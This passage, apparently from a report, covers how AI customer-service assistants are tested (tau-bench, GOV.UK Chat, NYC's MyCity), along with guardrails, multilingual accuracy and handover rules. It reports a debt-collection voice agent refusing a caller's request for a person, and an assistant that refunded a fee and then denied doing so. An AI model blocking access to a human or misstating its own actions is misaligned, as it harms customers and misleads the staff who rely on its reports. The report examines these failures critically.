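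A bank could easily copy the method by asking its chatbot about an overdraft fee in four ways (such as "Why did you take $35?" and "Can I get my fee back?"), repeating each question four times on the same account, and counting the case as passed only if all 16 answers are right.

### The tau-bench tests

The tau-bench family is the most widely used set of tests for whole customer-service conversations. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024. In each test, a language model plays a customer, following instructions that are hidden from the assistant. The assistant talks to the simulated customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change a database. Software then compares the final database with the correct one, so the score does not depend on how convincing the assistant sounds.

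The older tests have 50 tasks for an airline, 115 for an online shop and 114 for a telecoms company, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, so the assistant has to talk her through repairs to her phone. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* later added voice conversations and tests based on large collections of documents.

The document-based test simulates a bank with 698 documents. It is much harder than the others because the assistant does not receive the bank's rules in advance and must search the documents for them. It must also search for many of its tools, which only the documents mention. When Shi and colleagues instead put all the documents into the model's instructions, the best score was about 12%, less than half of what the best model achieved by searching.

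| Test | Tasks | What makes it difficult | Best first-try score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, retail and telecoms, by text | 279 | Following a policy and using tools | About 85% |
| The same kinds of task, by voice | – | Speech, interruptions and noise | 67% (April 2026) |
| Banking, by text | 97 | Finding the rules and tools in 698 documents | 51.3% |

Scores have risen quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice assistant's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text assistants. In banking, the best score was 25.5% in March 2026, and Shi and colleagues later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis now lists three models above 50%. The best banking score has roughly doubled since March, though the testers used somewhat different set-ups.

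The repeated trials are more useful to a bank than the headline score. GPT-5.5 solved 20.6% of the banking tasks in all four tries. If it had a 37.4% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 2% of them in all four. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks that it solves repeatedly, while it rarely or never solves others. A bank that identifies the tasks the assistant solves reliably can leave those to it and send the rest to staff.

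Most real customers want something simpler than the test's tasks, such as a balance or a new card, so a score of 51% also does not mean that an assistant would fail half of a bank's customers. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls, and some require 33. A model with an independent 93% chance of getting each call right would complete an average task without an error only about half the time.

Other features of the tests make them too easy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers vary less than real ones, who differ in expertise and write ungrammatical or ambiguous messages. Still, the simulation is fairly dependable. Experts checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent success.

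The tasks have faults as well. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the tests, criticises the original for including tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer, and for combining scores in a way that overstates some models' performance. Sierra has fixed some tasks, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses a corrected selection of the airline tasks. These corrections matter because each of the 50 airline tasks is worth two percentage points.

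The tests also measure models, whereas a bank deploys a model together with its own documents, limits and guardrails. A public score can help a bank choose which models to try, but it cannot replace a test of the finished assistant.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government has published results from real users of GOV.UK Chat, which writes answers from retrieved guidance and takes no actions. It is not a regulated service in the way a bank is, but people ask it the same kind of question, about tax, benefits and visas, and a wrong answer can cost them money.

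The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two pilots: one on a website, where 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and one in an app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90% in the latest, which GDS attributes to its data scientists' work and to better models.

Assessors marked strictly, rating an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. The inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. GDS does not report how many of the remaining 10% could have harmed someone. An answer might fail for leaving out a helpful link or for giving the wrong tax deadline, so the 90% figure is less alarming and less informative than it looks.

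The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, then out of every 100 such questions, about 79 got an accurate answer, nine got a flawed one and 12 got none. A firm that published only one of these percentages would hide a large part of the result.

GDS reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot. If the 90% figure comes from that review, its margin of sampling error is less than two percentage points. The satisfaction figures are much less reliable. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the assistant useful, but it lists only 45 responses, so the true figure could easily be 60% or 85%.

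Users also made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and all of them failed. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.6%. That limit assumes future attackers will be no better than the people in the pilots, although attackers learn. GDS sensibly does not promise that every attempt will fail.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the assistant to all users of the government's app on 14 May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and they have to opt in to use the assistant. If 100,000 of them ask two in-scope questions each and nine in 100 answers are flawed, around 18,000 answers would be flawed. That many flawed answers is a reason to keep sampling and to find out which flaws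 are serious.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it described illegal practices as legal. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a city law has forbidden since 2020. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

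The reporters chose questions where a mistake would matter, so their findings do not give an error rate. They do show that the city had not done enough simple testing. In an afternoon, an employee could have listed the 50 rules that small businesses most often break and asked the chatbot about each one.

The city knew about the risk. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that, days after the errors became public, the city had decided to leave the chatbot online.

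City officials then warned users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, improved some answers, and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025, they expanded it from business rules to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that in December 2025, more than two years after launch, the chatbot was still in beta testing and still did not give consistently accurate answers.

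In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

GOV.UK Chat and MyCity both answer questions about government rules, and both started in 2023. The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat with a dozen users and then with 1,000 (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). It opened the assistant to everyone with the app only after accuracy had risen by 14 points. New York put MyCity on an official website, widened its scope while it was still giving wrong answers, and relied on a warning to cover the errors. The models and budgets also differed, so testing may not explain the whole contrast, but GDS's approach seems unlikely to have let the advice about tips reach the public.

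### What guardrails cost

A firm that finds too many wrong answers can add a guardrail to block them. Guardrails also block some right answers, and the number depends on how often the assistant is wrong without them.

Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A guardrail blocks 80% of the wrong answers but also 5% of the right ones, or 40 wrong answers and 48 right ones. The error rate among the answers customers receive falls from 5% to 1.1%, but 88 customers get no answer.

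Suppose a better model makes only ten errors in 1,000 drafts, and the firm keeps the same guardrail. The guardrail then stops eight wrong answers and about 50 right ones. To justify keeping it, a wrong answer must do about seven times as much harm as a missing one, compared with a little more than twice as much in the first case. A firm should therefore retest its guardrails whenever it changes the model, and may find that a check it once needed now does more harm than good on low-risk questions.

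GOV.UK Chat has guardrails before and after the model writes an answer. The system rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number. This protects privacy, but it also rejects questions from people who paste in a letter that includes a helpline number. Another model reviews each draft answer, and users see only the answers that pass.

This review also takes time. Answers take 10.7 seconds on average, mainly because GDS chose more accurate but slower models. Users in its tests were more satisfied when answers came faster. GDS would like to show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some guardrails, because they check the complete answer and the customer would already have read part of it.

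A firm can reduce the trade-off by letting its assistant ask a clarifying question instead of refusing to answer. In the first pilot, GOV.UK Chat gave no answer to some questions because users had phrased them ambiguously, so GDS let it ask users what they meant. An assistant helping the overdraft customer could ask, "Was this a card payment or a cheque?" That is more useful than a guess or an apology because the opt-in rule covers one-time debit card payments but not cheques.

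GDS also allows partial answers instead of refusals when the guidance does not cover the whole question. This can be a good compromise, but its assessors often marked partial answers as inaccurate. A partial answer is safe only if it makes clear to the customer what is missing, because otherwise the omission is misleading.

Guardrails do not always reduce the number of correct answers, as Huyut's test with a second model showed. A firm can measure its own guardrail's effect only by counting the good answers it blocks as well as the bad ones it lets through.

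### What the results mean for each view

The evidence supports the case for relying on general duties, because careful testing is affordable. If an employee needs five minutes to mark a conversation, 3,000 conversations take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. A court deciding whether a large bank took reasonable care could fairly expect that much. But New York had every reason to test its chatbot properly, and reporters still had to expose its errors. General duties therefore need to be backed by a supervisor who asks for test results before customers are harmed.

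Supporters of a right to reach a person can best point to the 12% of in-scope questions that GOV.UK Chat did not answer. Some users also wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which GDS does not yet offer. The right helps the nine in 100 who received a flawed answer much less, because they probably did not know it was flawed.

The banking test supports caution about letting assistants act on complicated cases. There is less reason to stop them from composing answers, because GOV.UK Chat reached 90% accuracy by a strict standard. Whether that is good enough depends mostly on how many of the failures are serious, which GDS has not published.

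Rapid improvement supports the permissive view most, since a design that was reckless may be reasonable nine months later. That view also requires the most measurement. To tell reliably whether an assistant makes serious errors in 1% or 2% of conversations, a firm has to grade about 2,300 conversations, and as many again from human agents if it wants to compare the two. The repeated trials suggest that the firm should give the assistant freedom one task at a time, starting with the tasks it gets right on every try.

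## Whether customers get the same answer in every language

A bank that has tested its assistant only in English doesn't know how well it serves customers who write in Spanish. Even if the bank tests both languages, a single combined score can hide a difference between them. Suppose the assistant is right in 97% of English conversations and 92% of Spanish ones, and a fifth of conversations are in Spanish. The combined score is 96%, close to the English figure. But out of 10,000 conversations, 240 of the 8,000 in English and 160 of the 2,000 in Spanish contain a wrong answer. Spanish conversations are more than twice as likely to contain a wrong answer, and they make up 40% of the conversations that do.

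Many people depend on service in another language. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

### Two separate tests

Language fidelity involves a language test (whether the assistant replied in the customer's language) and a meaning test (whether the reply means the same as the firm's correct answer in its main language). If the overdraft customer asks in Spanish, a correct explanation of the opt-in rule in English passes only the meaning test, while a fluent Spanish reply that offers a goodwill refund but omits the opt-in rule passes only the language test.

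A fluent but wrong reply in Spanish is more dangerous than a reply in English, because a Spanish-speaking customer who receives English can see that something went wrong and use a translation app or ask for a person.

A firm needs to score a reply's language and its correctness separately, as *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) shows. The researchers gave five models factual questions preceded by an irrelevant sentence in another language. After a Hindi sentence, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, wrote 58% of its replies in the Hindi script, and automatic scoring counted 71% of its replies as hallucinated. The researchers then read 148 replies in the wrong script to questions the model had previously answered correctly, and found that 120 were still correct. Adjusting for this lowered the hallucination rate to 47%.

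### Replying in the right language

The language test is the easier of the two to automate. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) called the failure *language confusion* and built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure it, with 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages.

The benchmark's *line-level pass rate* is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. Software splits each reply at the line breaks and identifies the language of every line longer than four words. One English line in a ten-line Spanish reply makes the whole reply fail.

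The *word-level pass rate* is the share of replies with no stray foreign words, among those that passed the line-level check. The software searches for common English words in languages with their own script, such as Korean, but only for characters from other scripts in languages that use the Latin alphabet. The line-level check would probably label "Su overdraft fee no es reembolsable" as Spanish, and the sentence would then pass the word-level check because all its characters are Latin. A bank with Spanish-speaking customers therefore needs its own lists of English words that should not appear and product names that should.

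In 2024, 98.9% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed the line-level check when the prompt was in the target language, and 92.4% passed when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the rates were 46% and 30%. With prompts in the target language, Llama's pass rate was 98.3% in Spanish and 0% in Korean.

A bank's assistant probably falls between these two arrangements, because its instructions and documents are usually in English but the customer's message is in Spanish. The benchmark also leaves out material that is common in a bank's replies. Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that ask for lists or very short answers, and questions about American brands, because the software makes mistakes on them.

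Newer models do much better. Llama 3.1 70B, released three months after Llama 3, passed 99% of the time when prompted in the target language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found the same improvement in the 8B versions and in a copy of Llama 3 8B with extra multilingual training. This suggests that training can remove most of the problem.

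Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a ranked list of candidates, and some of the remaining errors arise when a model chooses a token in the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, had a wrong-language token among its candidates. The wrong-language token ranked first 57% of the time, so always taking the top candidate does not prevent the error. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, so software can block the wrong-language tokens and still leave the model a good choice.

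*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) instead proposes adjusting the model's internal calculations towards the desired language. In tests on 18 languages, this reduced language confusion and largely preserved the model's performance on its tasks. Methods like these require access to the model's inner workings, which a bank may not have if it rents the model from a supplier. Such a bank can still check the language of each finished reply and have the model rewrite any that are in the wrong one.

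A bank should also ask how its supplier calculates a "word pass rate". *TLPO* (2026) uses the term for the share of words in the right language, whereas Marchisio and colleagues count whole replies. If 100 Korean replies are 50 words long and ten of them contain one English word each, the rate is 99.8% by words and 90% by replies.

### How the meaning changes

A reply entirely in Spanish can still be wrong in ways that a fluent reader would not notice. Here are some hypothetical slips:

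| English answer | Faulty Spanish answer | How the customer may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank may not charge this fee unless you authorised it | El banco puede cobrar esta comisión a menos que usted la haya autorizado | The bank may charge her because she never agreed |
| You have 14 days to withdraw | Tiene quince días para cancelar | She has 15 days, although many speakers use the phrase for two weeks |
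| Reply by 03/04/2027 (March 4) | Responda antes del 03/04/2027 | She has until early April |
| The limit is $1,500 | El límite es de $1.500 | The limit is $1.50, if she is used to Mexican number formats |
| Turn on Overdraft Guard | Active la Guardia de sobregiros | She looks for a button that doesn't exist in the app |

The first error comes from a missing "no". The others come from conventions that differ between languages or countries, so a bank can prevent most of them with simple rules, such as writing months as words, copying amounts directly from the account system, and keeping a glossary of product names that the model must not translate.

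Customers' wording also causes errors. Dialects use different words for the same thing, as with the two Spanish words for an overdraft, and many customers mix languages. A customer might write, "Me cobraron un overdraft fee en mi debit card." The assistant should understand the English terms and still answer in Spanish. If it can't tell which language the customer prefers, it should ask once and remember the choice.

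Irrelevant text can also make a model refuse to answer. In the Tübingen study *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, all five models declined to answer at least 81% of the time when an unrelated English paragraph came before each question. Retrieval also adds text to the prompt, so if searches with Spanish words return the wrong English passages more often than searches with English words, Spanish speakers will get fewer answers.

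### Should a firm translate its documents?

Most firms write their policies in one language, and the best evidence suggests caution about translating all of them.

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapted the airline, retail and telecoms tasks of tau-bench to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, changing one part at a time. With everything in English, three models completed 62% of tasks on average. They completed 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and 51% when the policies, customer records and tool descriptions were too, with Thai lowest at 45%.

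A firm may therefore do better to keep its working library in English and have the model explain it in the customer's language. Bad translation may have caused some of the fall, though. A model translated the material, and the experiments used a version without the 2,894 corrections that reviewers later approved. The score also depends mainly on the final state of the database, so an assistant that took the right action but explained it wrongly could still score well.

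The firm still needs good translations of the documents that customers themselves read, such as contracts and fee schedules.

### Voice assistants

Speech adds errors at both ends of the conversation. The assistant can mishear *sesenta* (60) as *setenta* (70), or read an amount aloud incorrectly.

*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in 4,500 simulated customer-service calls. Task completion in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 percentage points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower than English in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean.

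The Korean and Mandarin losses came mostly from the identity check. The OpenAI and Google systems found the customer's record by an exact match in 81% to 85% of English calls but only 26% to 56% of Korean calls. Korean callers correctly gave their family name first, and the assistants often entered it in the given-name field. An assistant that speaks Korean well could therefore still lock a bank customer out of her account.

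Storing names in their original script, the obvious fix, had mixed results. On 30 retail tasks in each language, it raised one OpenAI system's completion rate in Mandarin from 36.7% to 53.3% but lowered it in Hindi from 63.3% to 36.7%. A Google system did equally well either way. The Mandarin gain amounts to only five tasks, so these results mainly show that a firm has to test its own system in each language.

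Some customers may be better served by typing than by speaking. Text systems completed 82.0% of the Korean tasks, compared with 40.9% for voice systems. The text systems used different models, so speech alone does not explain the gap. Even so, a firm could reasonably offer Korean chat before Korean calls.

The task scores also miss a type of error that matters a great deal to a bank. The researchers found wrong numbers, dates or currencies in about 1.5% of the spoken replies they checked. These errors could not affect task completion because the simulated customer read a transcript of the assistant's words, but a real customer would hear them.

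### Testing the meaning

A bank can test whether answers mean the same thing in English and Spanish by asking *matched questions*, the same questions in both languages, on identical accounts. Native speakers should write the Spanish questions as customers would ask them. *J-tau*, the Japanese customer-service benchmark, criticises the translated tasks of Nguyen and colleagues because machine translation produces unnatural conversations. An assistant may do well on tidy translated questions but badly on a message with regional slang and no accent marks.

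Asking the same questions in both languages also reduces the sample a bank needs. If the true error rates are 3% in English and 8% in Spanish, a bank that samples different conversations in each language needs about 325 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it asks the same questions in both, and every question that fails in English also fails in Spanish, about 160 pairs are enough. In practice the failures will overlap only partly, so the bank will need between 160 and 325 pairs.

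Nguyen and colleagues had native speakers grade samples of their translations on a scale that a bank could also use. A translation was "OK" if it was faithful and usable. A "minor issue" affected the wording but not the meaning, and a "major issue" could change the correct action or result. Of 1,004 items across the five languages, 132 had minor issues and four had major ones.

The distinction matters because unnatural wording is common and often harmless. In the tests by Ray and colleagues, assistants with female voices used masculine forms for themselves in about half of the Hindi calls. Customers would notice this, and some might trust the assistant less, but it would not cost them money. A bank that gave this error the same weight as a lost "no" could improve its score by fixing grammar while the serious errors remained.

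xAI's Grok completed the most tasks in every language, averaging 75.1%, but had the lowest score for the quality of its language and speech.

A bank that uses a model to judge its chatbot's answers has to check the model's judgments against those of native speakers in each language. Ray and colleagues did this for a model that judged whether wording sounded natural. Its agreement with people was 0.97 in Spanish but only 0.63 in Hindi, on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

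**Back-translation** means translating the Spanish answer back into English, usually by machine, and comparing the result with the original. An employee who reads no Spanish can do this in seconds, and it would expose the missing "no" in the table above. But it can hide other errors. The date 03/04/2027 comes back as the same digits, and the software may silently turn "$1.500" back into "$1,500".

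Back-translation is particularly likely to miss overly literal translations. Native reviewers working with Ray and colleagues objected to the Portuguese sentence "nenhum voo ainda foi voado", but it translates back into English as the ordinary "no flight has yet been flown". If the same model translates in both directions, it may also reverse its own mistakes, so the check won't reveal them.

Back-translation can also flag a good Spanish answer, because the answer may come back in different words. It is useful for choosing which answers a Spanish speaker should read first, but an answer that passes may still be wrong.

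### The EU's same-language condition

The EU directive on distance selling of financial services lets customers ask for a person, but that person may not speak their language. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, only requires the person to use the language of the information that the firm supplied before the contract.

Suppose a Romanian speaker in Germany is comparing policies from a German insurer. The insurer's chatbot replies to her in Romanian, but the insurer supplies its official information only in German. When she asks for a person, the insurer can give her a German speaker. If the chatbot delivered the official information in Romanian, she would have a much stronger claim to a Romanian speaker.

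The condition may therefore discourage firms from translating their official information, because they must provide staff who speak each language they add. They may have no such duty if they let a chatbot converse in 30 languages. This is odd for a rule meant to help customers understand. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) adds that before the customer signs, help from these staff should be free and available during the firm's business hours.

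Two other provisions help a little. The firm must tell customers which languages it uses for the contract and the information, and which it will use with them, if they agree, during the contract. Member states may set their own language requirements to make the information easy to understand. According to Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, Ireland plans not to go beyond the minimum on language and had not published its implementing law by 19 June 2026, when the rules were due to apply.

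### Human review in US health care

The United States has a more direct rule on machine translation, but only for health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a regulation under that section published in the eCFR, requires language help to be free, accurate and timely.

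If a provider uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care;
- accuracy is essential; or
- the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (2026), the lawyer Christina Nguyen points out that many health care documents are likely to meet at least one of these conditions. Instructions for taking a medicine clearly do, though a clinic's opening hours probably do not.

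The rule that a translator must review each text works well for an assistant that selects approved answers. A translator can review each Spanish text once, and the assistant can then send it to thousands of patients. The rule works poorly for an assistant that writes its own replies, because a patient in a live chat would have to wait while a translator read every message.

A provider's language help must be accurate whether or not its chatbot counts as machine translation. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes an official description of machine translation as automated, text-based and instant translation between languages. A system that drafts in English and then converts the draft clearly fits that description. A model that reads an English policy and explains it in Spanish is a harder case, because a provider might argue that it is writing directly in Spanish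 and not translating. Christina Nguyen notes that the rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also declined, in May 2024, to require human review of *all* machine translation. In a letter that December, it accepted that the required review may have to wait in an emergency, but said it must follow as soon as practicable and that patients should be warned about possible errors. A provider could not use this exception for routine night-time questions.

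The rule is still in force, although recent changes have raised doubts about it. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the same regulation that cover gender identity. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections on national origin, which cover people with limited English. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* explains that a March 2025 presidential order making English the official language did not remove the rule's duties.

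In July 2026, HHS also announced a rule ending *disparate-impact* liability, which covers policies that harm a group without any intent to discriminate, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (HHS, 2026). The rule took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people. A hospital whose assistant makes more errors in Spanish rarely intends that result, so patients have lost one way of challenging it. The specific duty to have a translator review the text is therefore more important.

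AB 1242, a bill pending in the California Senate in May 2026, would go further by excluding AI without human review from the definition of a qualified translator.

### An imperfect language or none

A firm that finds its assistant is less accurate in one language has to decide whether to offer it in that language at all. In the example at the start of this section, the Spanish assistant gives 1,840 right answers and 160 wrong ones. If those customers would otherwise get no answer, the assistant does more good than harm unless a wrong answer hurts over 11 times as much as a right one helps. A wrong answer could plausibly do that much harm when the question is about insurance cover, but not when it is about branch hours.

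The trade-off is much worse for customers if the bank has Spanish-speaking agents. If those agents are right 97% of the time, replacing them with the assistant shortens waits and lowers costs but produces 100 more wrong answers in every 2,000 conversations.

If a bank withdraws Spanish, customers can still paste the English answer into a free translation app, which has no information about the bank's products, or ask a relative. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) lists both overreliance on machine translation and untrained interpreters, including children, among the recurring problems in access to services. A tested assistant with a glossary and reviewed answers is likely to explain an overdraft fee better than a child interpreting for a parent.

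The bank can handle Spanish differently depending on the topic. It can let the assistant write its own Spanish replies where the matched questions show no serious gap, use translated and reviewed answers where an error would be expensive, and send everything else to a Spanish-speaking agent. The bank should be careful about cutting those agents as the assistant takes over more conversations, because customers who get wrong answers from it will then have nobody to ask in Spanish.

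## When an assistant should hand over to a person

The conditions under which an assistant hands a customer over to a person are its *triggers*. The usual ones are a request for a person, a subject on the firm's list, repeated failure by the assistant, signs that the customer is vulnerable, and low confidence in the answer. A firm needs several triggers because each one misses some customers who need a person's help.

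### Recognising who needs a person

A request for a person should be the easiest trigger to detect. If the customer asks by pressing a button, the software has nothing to interpret. In typed or spoken messages, it has to recognise "Can I talk to somebody?" and "Quiero hablar con alguien" as requests for a person, but not "My estate agent needs a bank statement".

An assistant can also understand a request for a person and refuse it. Futurism, citing a Wired report, describes an AI voice agent that called a Seattle man for the debt collector ProCollect about a $266 dispute he had already settled. The agent refused to connect him to a person, so he asked about repayment structure, hoping a technical question would get him transferred.

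A firm may reasonably ask what the problem is so that it can choose the right team, but it should transfer the customer whatever they reply. It can check this by counting how many times customers have to ask for a person.

Firms list subjects such as fraud, bereavement, hardship, self-harm and formal complaints because mistakes about them are expensive or because the law sets a procedure. A classifier or a keyword search compares each message with the list. Customers often describe these situations without naming them, and use the same words about other things, as these invented messages show:

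| Subject | Software may miss | Software may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | "I've never even been to Leeds" | "Your fees are a fraud" |
| Bereavement | "My husband always dealt with this account" | "My phone died halfway through" |
| Hardship | "Can I skip this month?" | "It's hard to find the payment page" |
| Self-harm | "I can't see a way out of this" | "Your hold music is killing me" |
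| Formal complaint | "I've told you about this twice" | "No complaints, thanks" |

A more sensitive classifier catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the subject. For example, suppose a bank has 100,000 conversations a month, 20 of them with customers at risk of harming themselves. A classifier that detects 90% of those customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would send staff 18 customers at risk and about 1,000 who are not, so only one alarm in 57 would be real. If each handoff costs $8, the bank spends about $450 for each at-risk customer it reaches, which is plainly worth it. The assistant should also show a crisis line number immediately, because an agent may take several minutes to answer.

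For some listed subjects, the assistant should act before it hands over. A customer who reports a stolen card needs it blocked within seconds, so the assistant should block it and then transfer her. This is consistent with a standard for financial AI products from Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation. The standard calls for direct human supervision of critical services such as fraud reports, account lockouts and account closures, but does not require a person to carry out every step.

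Some lenders let AI handle hardship requests first. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), borrowers use it to ask for more time or smaller payments, and staff review cases where the borrower still can't afford the terms. This saves staff time on easy cases, but it relies on the borrower to object. Someone ashamed of her debts may accept a plan she can't afford, and no employee will review it. A lender could also send a case to staff whenever the new payment exceeds what the borrower appears, from her account, to have left after rent and bills.

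Software can detect repeated failure by counting how often a customer rephrases a question or rejects an answer. It will miss a customer who closes the chat and starts again, or who gives up and phones, unless the firm links her conversations. The limit on failed attempts before a handover should be low. If an assistant solves 600 of 1,000 problems at the first attempt, 100 at the second and 30 at the third, the third attempt delays 300 customers to help 30.

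Vulnerability is the hardest condition to detect. An entry in an energy supplier's Priority Services Register is good evidence of it, and so is a message that mentions illness or a lost job. Consumer Reports wants products to escalate in tiers as a user's urgency or distress rises. However, software that looks for distress relies on how customers express themselves, which can be misleading. A mother whose son depends on breathing equipment might write one calm sentence, while another customer might type in capitals because she finds them easier to read.

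Vulnerable customers do not always want to deal with a person. A deaf customer may prefer chat to a phone call, and someone in debt may find it less embarrassing to talk to a machine. The assistant should usually offer to transfer these customers to a person and let them choose.

### A decision rule

For the remaining conversations, the firm has to decide how much risk of error to accept. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant makes a harmful error, *q* the chance that a human agent makes one, *C* the cost of the error, and *H* the cost of the handoff, including the customer's wait. If the assistant keeps the conversation, the expected cost is *pC*. If an agent takes over, it is *qC* + *H*. The assistant should therefore hand over when

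(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *H*

which is the same as *p* > *q* + *H*/*C*.

With *q* at 1%, *C* at $400 and *H* at $8, the threshold for *p* is 3%. The $8 could be $5 of an agent's time plus a 12-minute wait, valued at $15 an hour. The threshold changes a great deal with the cost of an error:

| Question | Cost of an error | Hand over when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| When does the branch open? | $5 | Never |
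| How do I replace my card? | $40 | 21% |
| Why was my dispute rejected? | $400 | 3% |
| Does my policy cover this operation? | $8,000 | 1.1% |

The threshold never falls below *q*, because a handoff cannot reduce errors if the agent is as likely as the assistant to make one. For the operation, the decision depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too small to estimate for a single conversation. It makes more sense to put such questions on the list of subjects that always go to staff.

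Here too, the firm has to count customers' losses as well as its own. If a wrong refusal costs the customer $400 but only one customer in ten complains and gets the money back, a firm that counts only its own losses might set *C* at $40 instead of $400. That would raise the threshold from 3% to 21%.

Understaffing has a similar effect. If the bank cuts its staff until the wait is an hour, *H* rises to $20 and the threshold to 6%, so the assistant keeps more of the risky conversations and the bank appears to need fewer agents. The bank should use the current wait when deciding what to do with a customer tonight, but use the wait customers would have with adequate staff when deciding how many agents to employ.

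The formula also does not account for answers that are useless but harmless. An assistant that keeps repeating an irrelevant reply may have a very low *p*, so repeated failure needs its own trigger for handover.

### When the confidence estimate is wrong

Nobody can observe *p* during a conversation, so the software has to estimate it. It can prompt the model to rate its confidence, generate several answers and check whether they agree, or measure how closely the retrieved passages match the question. All of these methods can mislead. For example, if the model is working from last year's fee schedule, its answers can all agree on the same wrong fee.

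A risk estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often errors occur, so that about 2% of the conversations with an estimated risk of 2% contain a harmful error. If 1,000 conversations have this estimate, the assistant keeps them all because 2% is below the 3% threshold. If their true risk is 8%, they will contain 80 harmful errors, which cost $32,000. Handing them all over would cost $12,000 ($8,000 for the handoffs and $4,000 for the agents' ten errors), so the poor estimate adds $20,000 in costs.

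Too little confidence also costs money, though less in this example. If the software estimates 5% when the true figure is 2%, the assistant hands over 1,000 conversations it should have kept, which loses $4,000.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for some groups of conversations. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 conversations are in English, with a true risk of 1%, and 100 are in Spanish, with a true risk of 11%. Together they contain 20 errors, exactly the 2% the software predicted, yet all the Spanish conversations should have gone to agents. A firm therefore has to check calibration separately for each language and subject.

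The firm needs to mark about 1,600 conversations with a true risk of 2% to have an 80% chance of confirming that their risk is below the 3% threshold. It may never have that many for a rare language or subject, so a fixed handover rule is safer in those cases than one based on a probability.

Long conversations need separate checks. Consumer Reports asks that a product's uncertainty stay calibrated over many questions and that its confidence not grow beyond the evidence. When a customer keeps objecting, something is often wrong, so the assistant should not sound surer each time.

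### What should happen during a handoff

By the time the overdraft customer reaches an agent, she may have spent ten minutes explaining in Spanish that she never agreed to the fee. If the agent asks for her card number and says "How can I help?" in English, most of that effort is lost.

The human agent should receive a record of which identity checks the customer has passed, so that the customer doesn't have to repeat them. The record should list the specific checks because a date of birth and some card digits may be enough to discuss a fee but not to change an address. Otherwise, a fraudster who passed the assistant's simpler check could use the handoff to gain wider access.

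The agent also needs the transcript and the log of account actions. A busy agent will probably prefer a summary, and a model can write one, but it should come with both records. Huyut's tests showed that an assistant may refund a fee and then deny having done so. An agent who reads only a summary of the chat could refund the same $35 again.

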